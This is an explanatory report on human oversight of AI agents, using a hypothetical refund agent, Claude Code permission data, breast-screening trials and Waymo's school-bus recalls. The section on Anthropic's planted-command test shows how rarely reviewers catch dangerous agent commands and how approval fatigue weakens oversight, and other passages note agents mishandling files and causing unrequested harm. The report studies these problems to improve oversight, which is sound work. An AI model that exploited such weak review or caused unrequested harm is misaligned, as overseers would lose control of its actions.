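Agents also stop without any outside check. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 stops by Claude Code and 500,000 interruptions by its users. These were the most common:

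| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
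| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Only 11% of the stops were requests for approval, and many of the others were clarifying questions. In Claude Code, the same person usually sets the task, answers the questions and approves the actions, but the retailer has to separate these roles. The customer with two jackets should say which one to refund. But an employee should approve a doubtful refund, because a customer who gains from a mistake has little reason to object.

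Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before it starts, may also affect the figures. An agent that stopped at random intervals would probably also ask more questions on longer tasks. To find out whether the stops were useful, researchers would have to compare the outcomes when the agent stopped with those when it continued. The data come from a single product used mainly for programming, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking Claude's classifications by hand.

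New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users were watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, and argues against rules that require a person to approve every action. Relying on people to step in works for a programmer who follows one agent and can usually reverse its changes. The retailer has no one watching all 10,000 requests, so its agent still needs to pause for review before issuing refunds that can't be reversed.

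Such pauses may be rare. Claude classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers as irreversible. The retailer's share could be higher, because much of its agent's work is sending money and writing to customers.

### Services where people finish the task

Some companies have people complete tasks that their agents can't. In September 2026, Meta tested this with Muse, a personal agent that can phone businesses to book a haircut or ask for a price. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse* cites internal posts showing that the company had contractors make some of the calls for half of its employees. One employee had reported that an insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. People's calls succeeded up to 95% to 98% of the time in some tests, more often than the AI's.

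Using human callers created a privacy problem because users thought they were giving their information to software. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes an employee's account of a tester who learned only after the call that a person had made it, and who worried about the information they had shared. Meta assured employees that the contractors had received extensive training in protecting data, but one employee objected that training isn't a security mechanism. A contractor might, for example, hear about a medical appointment that the user would have preferred to arrange in private.

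A Meta vice-president admitted that starting the test without proper disclosure was "a miss" and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now, according to The Business Times. A spokesperson described employees' response as overwhelmingly positive and said Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

Other companies have relied on people in similar ways. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* gives the example of Duplex, Google's system for making reservations by phone. In 2019, people started about a quarter of its calls and had to help with 15% of the rest. People therefore took part in about 36% of calls, so Duplex's coverage was about 64%. Perplexity, an AI search company, acknowledged that people occasionally helped its shopping agent but didn't disclose how often, so outsiders can't tell how much of the service's success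 is due to the agent.

Customers may expect the retailer's employees to see their orders, but not an outside contractor to read the whole conversation. The retailer can tell customers before the hand-over that a person will see the case, and give the reviewer only what the decision requires. For a two-payment refund, that means the order, the amounts and the payment methods. The reviewer doesn't need to know about an illness the customer mentioned while explaining the return. When a case requires the full conversation, the agent can ask the customer's permission before passing it on.

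## How often human reviewers catch the agent's errors

The employee who reviews a two-payment refund may approve a wrong one even with a good hand-over message. If that happens often, the review isn't worth its $6. In other settings, reviewers catch from about 14% to 75% of errors, depending largely on what they can see and what they have to decide.

### A test with planted commands

Anthropic published the most direct test in August 2026, when it replaced most of Claude Code's approval requests with an automatic check. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. As they worked, Claude Code asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous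 command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
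| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands the check blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to spot.

The testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

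In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are for harmless commands that a careful user would also approve, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although they also reject plans because they want something different. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

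There are good reasons to be cautious about the 13.6%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption. Its check is designed to block destructive and irreversible actions, so clearly dangerous commands were a favourable test for it. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands. The company also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions that used the check. But it looked only at sessions its safety system had flagged, and it used a model to grade them. People who choose manual approval may also do different work from those who use the check.

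The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

These doubts affect the exact figure more than the conclusion. Developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects would still miss most of them. If the retailer's employees caught errors at the same rate as the testers, they would correct about eight of the 60 wrong refunds a week. This would save about $330, while the reviews would cost $1,200.

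### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Reviewers can miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They can also miss one because of approval fatigue, which sets in when people have to approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on both problems in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that either problem can exist long before a failure reveals it.

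In Anthropic's test, people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the main reason they caught so few. Shorter shifts and fewer cases can reduce fatigue, but a well-rested reviewer may still trust the agent too much.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, found a clear case of automation bias. They asked participants to identify birds in photographs and showed some participants suggestions from a simulated AI. For two similar kinds of woodpecker, the suggestions were wrong four times out of five. Participants who saw the suggestions did significantly worse on the woodpeckers than those who worked alone, so they must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right.

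People become more sceptical when they notice errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the AI less when they saw more errors. An employee who reviews an agent that is nearly always right rarely sees the errors that would make them more sceptical.

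Because reviewers tire, escalating more cases can also let more errors through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this in a model of reviewers whose attention declines with each request. Suppose the retailer's employees catch 80% of errors when they review only the 200 two-payment refunds, so they correct 48 of the 60 errors. If the retailer instead uses the classifier that escalates 454 cases, the queue contains 61 errors. If the extra work lowers the catch rate to 70%, the employees correct only 43. The 70% is invented, and the paper's results come from calculations, not tests on people, so the retailer would have to find out how quickly its own reviewers tire.

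Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors over months. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation," in which operators get less practice as a system does more of the work, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. An employee who no longer calculates refunds may become slower to notice a wrong one. The paper's evidence for this effect in people who use AI agents is still early, and some of it is self-reported.

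### Breast screening

Medicine has larger trials of people and algorithms working together. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each woman's scan and decide whether to recall her for further tests. An algorithm can reduce their work by deciding which scans need two readers, one or none.

Google DeepMind (2023) and Google Research developed an early system of this kind, CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading and when to defer to clinicians. On British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and clinicians' workload by 66%. But the researchers ran it on stored records, in what the company called "hypothetical medical settings", so clinicians could not change their behaviour in response to it.

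A Swedish trial has since tested a simpler rule on real patients. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

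The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference, roughly 82 cancers against 93, could easily be due to chance. The trial established that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. It also required 44% less reading, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.1.

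*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial that compared two ways of reading scans from the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, the AI declared low-risk scans normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The second method reduced the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls for further tests rose by 15%, more than the trial's limit for calling the two methods equivalent. The improvement also can't be credited to the routing alone, because the radiologists had the AI's help.

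*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* simulates two ways for the AI to send some scans to a single human reader and act as the second reader itself. It estimates that one would save 44% of the work but miss one cancer that routine screening found, while the other would save 37% and miss none.

Radiologists can also overrule an AI when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used scans from 50,000 British women whose later health was known. An AI replaced the second radiologist, and radiologists settled any disputes between the two readings as they normally would. They correctly rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also rejected its warnings about some women who were later found to have cancer. Screening with the AI was still about as accurate as screening with two human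 readers.

Human reviewers limit what a better AI can contribute when they reject its correct findings. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* reports that an AI detected 25% of the interval cancers that two radiologists had missed. The women with those cancers benefit only if the radiologist who makes the final decision believes the AI.

### Why catch rates differ

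Radiologists using ordinary double reading caught about 74% of cancers, by a rough estimate from the Swedish figures. They found 5.1 per 1,000 women, and another 1.76 per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. They probably caught a higher share of the visible cancers, since some of the cancers that appeared later could not have been seen on the original scan. The estimate also combines results from two stages of the trial.

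The radiologists did far better than Anthropic's testers even though the errors they were looking for were rarer. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports that more than 99% of screening scans show no cancer. The testers had one dangerous command among perhaps dozens of requests. Rarity probably makes errors easier to miss, but it can't explain this difference. Radiologists have years of training, and looking for cancer is their whole task. The testers were trying to finish a programming task when the dangerous request interrupted them.

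A person who approves a command often sees only its text, whereas radiologists also examine the scan itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request gave them too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but even an alert user can't tell from it what the script will do.

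What reviewers are asked to decide also matters. A radiologist has to decide whether to recall a woman, while a programmer who sees "Allow this command?" only has to confirm a choice the agent has already made. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that can instead return control to a person, who then changes the details of an action or adds missing information before the action runs.

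The retailer could ask its employees to enter the correct split before they see the agent's proposal. Then they couldn't simply agree with the agent, and software could compare the two answers. But the employees would have to redo the whole calculation, so this makes sense only until the coded rule is ready.

More human involvement doesn't always improve an agent's results. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people who helped an agent plan everyday tasks and then carry them out. They could fix a poor plan, but their changes sometimes made the agent perform worse, and taking part required much more mental effort.

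Time per case probably matters too, although none of these studies varied it separately. Five minutes is enough to check $80 and $40 against a payment record, but a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time will feel pressure to take less time.

On most of these points, the retailer's employees are in a better position than Anthropic's testers. Errors make up 30% of the cases they review, they can see the payment record, and reviewing is their job. Their catch rate should therefore be well above 14%, but these studies don't show whether it reaches the 50% at which review breaks even.

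### Telling reviewers where the agent fails

The failure register can help by showing reviewers what to look for. Cabrera and colleagues tested this with 225 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's suggestions, and some saw both the suggestions and a note on any type of case the AI did badly on. A typical note gave the AI's accuracy for that type of case as only 20%. Each person judged 30 cases, including ten of the types the AI did badly on.

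People who saw the notes did significantly better on the woodpeckers than people who saw only the AI's suggestions, and about as well as people working alone. But the notes didn't help people recognise fake reviews in the groups where the AI was weak. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, so even when they learned that the AI was probably wrong, they couldn't reliably work out the right answer themselves.

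People with the AI's suggestions and the notes were more accurate overall than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on hotel reviews and 8 on birds. Part of this gain came from cases without notes, where people relied more on an AI that was usually right. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the suggestions but no notes in any of the three tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the notes.

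Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people about the AI's weak and strong regions before they started work. An algorithm found regions where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described those regions. The two tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a model from 2022.

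| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after teaching | 82.6% | 74.4% |

Teaching raised accuracy on the photographs by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain, but made no difference on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI outperformed people on the questions by too much for teaching to help, and that people could already tell from its explanations when it was unsure. A similar lesson that used regions from Domino, the slice-discovery program, did not improve accuracy significantly.

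Some participants saw a recommendation with each case about whether to use the AI's answer. Adding these recommendations to the teaching brought no further benefit. On the exam questions, people who got only the recommendations scored 69.8%, lower than people who got neither recommendations nor teaching, though the difference could be due to chance. A warning on each case may therefore not help, and people can come to ignore repeated warnings.

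Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) later looked for reasons why teaching had failed on the exam questions. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, they asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the same descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting its errors, but they saw the same questions both times and there was no untaught comparison group. The study also didn't measure whether people gave more correct answers, and someone may know that the AI is wrong but still be unable to answer the question.

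The average also hid some large declines. People's success at anticipating the AI's errors rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People apparently applied some descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't fit. Some of the descriptions were probably also poor. Stringham and colleagues tested the method that produced them on groups of questions with known high error rates, and its descriptions matched those groups only moderately well.

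The retailer's arrangement avoids some of these problems. Software checks whether a refund falls in the failure region, so the employee can't misapply the region's description. The hand-over message also gives the employee what they need to find the correct amounts. The experiments support this design only indirectly, because they used photographs, reviews and exam questions rather than an agent's pending actions.

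The same reasoning suggests that a warning will do little good when employees have no better way to decide than the agent does. For example, telling them how often the agent misjudges what to offer upset customers won't improve their own decisions.

### What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues summarise what the people in charge must be able to do:

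- watch for signs that the system is behaving abnormally
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation.

Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, these are not yet in force and probably won't cover an ordinary refund agent.

The article is unusual in naming automation bias as a problem. But reviewers who can override a system may not notice when they should. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command with one click, and they still approved 86% of the dangerous ones. Mitchell and colleagues criticise rules of this kind for including little about whether reviewers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. They want developers to build in pauses and displays that help people follow what an agent is doing, and employers to rotate reviewers and maintain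 their skills.

A reviewer who can't do the job properly may still get the blame. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that radiologists remain responsible for what they miss, even when software sorts the scans to speed up their work. It also argues that clinicians who use their judgment reasonably and openly should not be liable. But a record that shows only who clicked "approve" can't establish whether that person had the time or information to judge.

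In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the business adviser Dan Leiva complains that companies often appoint a reviewer without giving them real authority. He argues that reviewers must be able to object without being penalised. This is one adviser's opinion, but employees would have an obvious incentive to approve refunds if the retailer measured them by how many they clear in an hour. Each rejection would take them extra time, while a wrong approval might never be discovered.

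A named reviewer who misses many errors can still be useful, because the customer then has someone who can explain a decision and reverse it. But the retailer should make the owner of the register entry responsible for the agent's error rate, not an employee who has five minutes for each refund.

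## Checking that the arrangement works and keeping it current

The retailer's trigger and reviewers handle only a small share of the week's 10,000 requests. To find out whether the whole arrangement works, the retailer also has to check requests that no employee has seen, and repeat the check whenever the agent changes.

### Four measures

Suppose the retailer still uses the classifier that guesses from customers' messages which orders have two payment methods. The classifier escalates 454 requests a week and leaves 9,546 to the agent. If someone checked what the agent did or proposed in every case, the results would look like this:

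| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 393 | 61 | 454 |
| Handled by the agent alone | 9,107 | 439 | 9,546 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The retailer can calculate four measures from this table:

- Coverage, the share of requests the agent completes without escalation, is 95.5%.
- The error rate among cases the agent handled alone is 439 out of 9,546, or 4.6%.
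- Missed escalations are the agent's errors that never reached an employee. There are 439 of them, or 88% of all its errors.
- Needless escalations are escalated cases that the agent would have got right. There are 393 of them, or 87% of the cases employees reviewed.

About 427 of the 439 missed errors lie outside the two-payment region, where the agent is wrong so rarely that review would cost more than it saves. Only 12 are split refunds that the classifier overlooked. The needless escalations are a bigger problem. Any trigger for the region would also escalate 112 of them, which are split refunds that the agent got right, but the other 281 are false alarms. A rule that counts payment methods would avoid both the 12 missed split refunds and the 281 false alarms.

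The retailer needs several measures because it can improve any one of them by making another worse. If it escalated every case, the agent would make no unreviewed errors, but coverage would be zero. The retailer should also count the errors that reach customers after review. If employees correct 80% of the 61 errors they see, about 12 remain, which brings the total reaching customers to 451 a week.

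The software's logs are enough to calculate coverage. To count needless escalations, the software can save each of the agent's proposals and compare it with the employee's decision. But when an employee approves a wrong refund, the escalation is wrongly counted as needless. If employees caught only half of the 61 errors, the count would be about 424 instead of 393. The other two measures require someone to check cases that the agent handled alone.

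### Auditing cases that nobody reviewed

Some of the errors in those 9,546 cases will produce no complaint and no sign of doubt from the agent. A retailer that studies only complaints and escalated cases could miss a new failure region as it grows, even while improving how it handles the known ones.

To remedy this, the retailer picks 200 of the 9,546 cases at random each week, and someone who knows the business compares each result with the records. If the error rate stays at 4.6%, the sample should contain about nine errors, with between 4 and 15 in about 96% of weeks and 16 or more in about 2%. A count that high suggests an unrecorded failure region or a general decline in the agent's work.

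A lower count is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose the retailer starts accepting returns through parcel lockers, and the agent gets half of the 300 weekly locker returns wrong. The error rate among cases it handles alone rises to 6%, so the sample should contain about 12 errors. It would contain 16 or more in only about 15% of weeks. Even if the retailer combined four weeks of audits and used an equally strict threshold, it would detect the rise only about 40% of the time.

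The auditor should therefore read the errors as well as count them. On average, three of the 12 errors would involve parcel lockers, which is enough to make someone suspicious. The retailer could then check all of that week's locker returns.

Auditors can miss errors too. If they catch 80% of them, they will find about seven of every nine, and the retailer will think its agent makes fewer errors than it does. An auditor can reduce this risk by working out the correct result before looking at what the agent did. A second person can also recheck part of the sample.

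If auditing a case costs $6, the same as a review, the audit costs $1,200 a week. Correcting the nine errors would save only about $370, so the audit is worthwhile mainly for what the retailer learns about other cases. The locker errors would cost $6,000 a week. The retailer might audit 50 cases in a quiet week and 200 after a new release or a change in its business.

### Thresholds that help some people less than others

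The retailer could also try to reduce the 439 missed errors by raising the confidence threshold below which the agent escalates. This may improve average accuracy but do little for some customers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) shows that classifiers that decline to answer when unsure can widen existing accuracy gaps between groups of people. Jones and colleagues call this insidious because average accuracy usually improves, so the system appears to be working well.

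Suppose 800 of the retailer's 9,800 other requests come from customers writing in a second language. The agent gets 12% of those wrong, compared with 3.8% of the remaining 9,000. The retailer escalates the 10% of requests in each group on which the agent is least confident. In the larger group, the agent's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong, so the escalated requests include 60% of the group's errors. In the second-language group, its confidence doesn't drop when it misreads a request, so the escalated requests include only about 10% of the errors.

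| | Error rate before | Error rate among cases the agent still handles |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language customers | 12% | 11.9% |
| Other customers | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| All | 4.5% | 2.5% |

The overall error rate falls by almost half, but second-language customers hardly benefit. Their error rate was three times that of other customers and is now seven times that of other customers. If the agent were more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, escalation would raise the error rate among the second-language requests the agent kept.

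Jones and colleagues attribute such results to how a model's confidence is distributed over its right and wrong answers within each group. Raising the threshold removes many errors only in groups where the wrong answers have low confidence. According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey that discusses their work, the problem arises when a model relies on a clue that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't for some groups. The survey adds that a model's accuracy when it answers every case is a strong indicator of how large the gap will become.

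In experiments by Jones and colleagues, letting the model decline to answer worked well when it was already equally accurate for all groups. Training the model to do better on the group for which it is least accurate is one way to get closer to equal accuracy. A retailer that buys its model can't easily do this, but it can treat second-language requests as a suspected failure region and test them like any other.

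The weekly audit is too small for that test. A random sample of 200 would include about 16 second-language requests and two errors among them, so the retailer would need a separate, larger sample from that group. The retailer should also measure how often it escalates each group's cases, because more escalations can mean longer waits. Jones and colleagues studied only accuracy and left the cost and fairness of unequal escalation to later research.

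### Regression tests

Each entry in the failure register can supply a regression test, which checks that something that used to work still does. For the split refunds, the retailer saves a set of requests with their payment records and correct amounts, then runs the agent on them in a test environment. The set should also include cases just outside the failure region, such as an order paid for with one card and a discount code, because a repair can make the agent start splitting refunds it should leave whole.

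The retailer should rerun every test when it changes the model or the agent's instructions or tools, even if the change seems unrelated. It should run each test several times, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs.

Another kind of test runs on live traces. Dar describes checks that fail whenever a known error returns, such as an agent skipping a required tool or putting a password in a report for users. Some are simple database queries, and others use a small decision model to answer a yes-or-no question about each trace. An AI coding agent can also find the bug fixes among recent software changes and write a check for each. Dar's system also produces scheduled reports on surprising behaviour in new traces. These reports could alert the retailer to a new failure region early, but they can't replace a random audit, because they focus on behaviour that looks unusual and a wrong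 refund may look normal.

Stored tests also miss changes in where the agent fails. A new model might handle two payment methods well but fail when a customer uses three, or the retailer might introduce a "buy now, pay later" option that its saved cases don't include. The stored tests would all pass in both cases, so whenever the business changes, the owner of each related entry should check whether the entry's condition still describes the right cases and add recent examples to the test set.

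### When to end a treatment

Suppose a new release of the agent gets 29 of 30 fresh split refunds right. That is 97%, well above 85%, the point at which review starts to cost more than it saves. But the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. The true rate could still be below 85%, so the retailer doesn't yet have enough evidence to stop the reviews.

Thirty correct refunds out of 30 would have been enough, with an interval of 89% to 100%. But an agent that is right 97% of the time has only a 40% chance of a perfect score on 30 cases, so the sample is too small to identify a good agent reliably. A larger sample allows a few errors, since 57 right out of 60 gives an interval of 86% to 98%. The retailer has to choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the interval clears 85% may stop during a lucky run.

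The retailer can easily get the larger sample here, because 200 of these refunds arrive every week and it can compare all of them with the payment record. It can end the reviews once the agent is reliably above 85%, although the register's condition for closing the entry is stricter.

A coded rule makes it harder to tell when the rule is no longer necessary. Once the rule calculates the split, the agent no longer does, and the 30% error rate in the register becomes less relevant over time. The retailer can occasionally have the agent propose a split without carrying it out and compare it with the rule's answer. If the agent has become accurate enough, the retailer can remove the rule and its trigger.

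A closed entry should stay in the register with its date, versions and regression test. If the test fails after a later release, the owner can reopen the entry and restore the old treatment.

### A real failure region: Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) explains that all 50 states require vehicles to halt for a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Since 2025, Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past such buses. The condition is easy to state, and attempts to handle it have included a software fix, help from a remote worker and a request to narrow the cars' operating domain.

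The first federal inquiry followed a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. On 22 September 2025, the car approached a stopped bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the form that opened the inquiry, listed only this incident. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

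Waymo's engineers found a cause that month while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars have long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The change to one component had caused errors in another that had previously worked. A regression test with stopped school buses might have caught the problem before the release.

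The fix in effect made the software prioritize staying still for a stopped school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo installed it on its cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. Waymo reported that the fault had caused no collisions.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. The Austin Independent School District alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November, so at least seven were not among the 12. Some may have had a different cause, which the fix might not address. Waymo reports that it tested the change successfully before installing it, but the recall report includes no results. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an error.

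### The request to suspend service

On 20 November, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, the district's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations had happened after the company wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of those five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

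Those five violations don't show that the completed fix failed. The 19 recordings ended on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix. Later violations are better evidence that it failed. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December, and Education Week (2026) reported in January that the district had documented 23 incidents and that incidents had continued after the recall.

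In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, written for NHTSA on 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would suspend service at these times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but not the suspension. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the software fixes were sufficient. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment".

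In its defense, Waymo told CBS News that its cars had one-fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and one-twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. But these figures are averages over all driving, so they can be correct even if the cars handle stopped school buses badly.

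Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). That could be true, because people pass stopped buses very often. School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a little over 7,000 passes in the Austin district, and Waymo's cars account for only a tiny part of them.

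A fair comparison, however, requires knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered one (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*). Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass stopped buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include rates for either group.

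The safety record matters in deciding whether to suspend service, because if Waymo had stopped for more than eight hours each school day, human drivers would have made some of the same trips, perhaps with more crashes. But the district was worried about a particular danger to children, and a suspension would have been temporary. Waymo might also have been able to avoid streets with school bus stops during those hours, and it would have lost less business that way.

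Waymo has used temporary measures for another failure region. In May 2026, it issued a recall because its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), all the affected cars had received an interim remedy.

### The car that stopped and asked

On 12 January 2026, about eight weeks after Waymo completed the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

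The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and no one crashed.

The arrangement worked correctly until the worker answered. The car stopped and escalated the case before doing anything dangerous, but the worker's mistake then led to a violation. The November fix could not have prevented this, because it changed how the car weighs staying still against getting out of the way, not how people answer the cases it escalates. The retailer also has to count errors that remain after review, because this case would look like a success if only escalations were counted.

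The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In its preliminary account, it doesn't explain why the worker answered "No", what images they could see or how long they had to decide. Waymo could improve the picture if it was unclear, or, if the worker was hurried or careless, require a second person to confirm before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. Software could also keep the car stopped whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the worker answers. NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December what role remote assistance plays around stopped buses and how the company changes the screens its workers use.

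### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. It reported that most of the incidents in its earlier evaluation had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not yet reached a conclusion on either question.

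Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so it didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced how often the cars made the error. The period after the fix is much longer than the period from the faulty release to the fix. Suppose the cars passed ten stopped buses a week for nine weeks before the fix and three a week for 36 school weeks afterwards. There would be 90 incidents before the fix and 108 after it, even though the weekly number fell by 70%. The number of cars on the road and how closely people watched them may also have changed. NHTSA's notice doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, so readers can't calculate an error rate for either period.

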